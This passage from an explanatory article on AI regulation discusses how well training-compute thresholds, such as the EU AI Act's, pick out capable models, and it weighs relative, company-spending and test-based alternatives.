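Finally, capability also depends on what happens after training. OpenAI's o3 does much better on some tests when it can use tools such as a web browser, with no change in training compute. Users can also pay to run a reasoning model for longer on each problem. Scher's estimates don't account for this, so some of the fall in training compute he measured is a shift of cost from training to use. He considers the shift minor and cites a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. His critic replied that the cost of running the model does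 matter for harder tasks.

Most of this affects the capability a given amount of compute produces much more than how labs rank against each other. A lab with more chips can also do more reinforcement learning, generate more synthetic data and run its models for longer.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the measure is roughly comparable across companies. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test. According to Pinsent Masons, the EU AI Act expects developers to know in advance that they will meet its compute threshold, because they allocate compute up front. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

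A threshold used as a filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The EU's threshold still does this at the frontier, where GPT-5 and Grok 4 are far above it. It is much less reliable for the efficient models that follow a few months later. That may be acceptable if regulators have already studied the same abilities in the leading models. But many of these later models are open-weight, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

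A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Efficiency gains that all labs share wouldn't affect it, because it depends only on relative compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵ FLOP and would cover only Grok 4 and GPT-5 of the eight 2025 flagships ranked earlier. One very inefficient run would raise the threshold for every lab, and the strongest efficient models would not be covered.

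Epoch AI mentions the option of applying rules to companies instead of individual models. A threshold based on a company's annual spending on AI research would include the experiments, reward models and synthetic data that a model's training compute total leaves out, and would be harder to avoid by splitting work between several models. But it would still favour followers. Judging by compute spending in 2025, a $1 billion threshold would cover Anthropic but not Z.ai or MiniMax, regardless of what their models could do.

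Regulators concerned about a specific ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, eventually have to test for it. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with automated benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating the riskiest uses of AI. Full expert testing of every model would be slow and expensive, so regulators could use compute to decide which models to test first. Cheap automated tests could then screen models below the compute threshold, since a fixed threshold misses more models with the ability each year.
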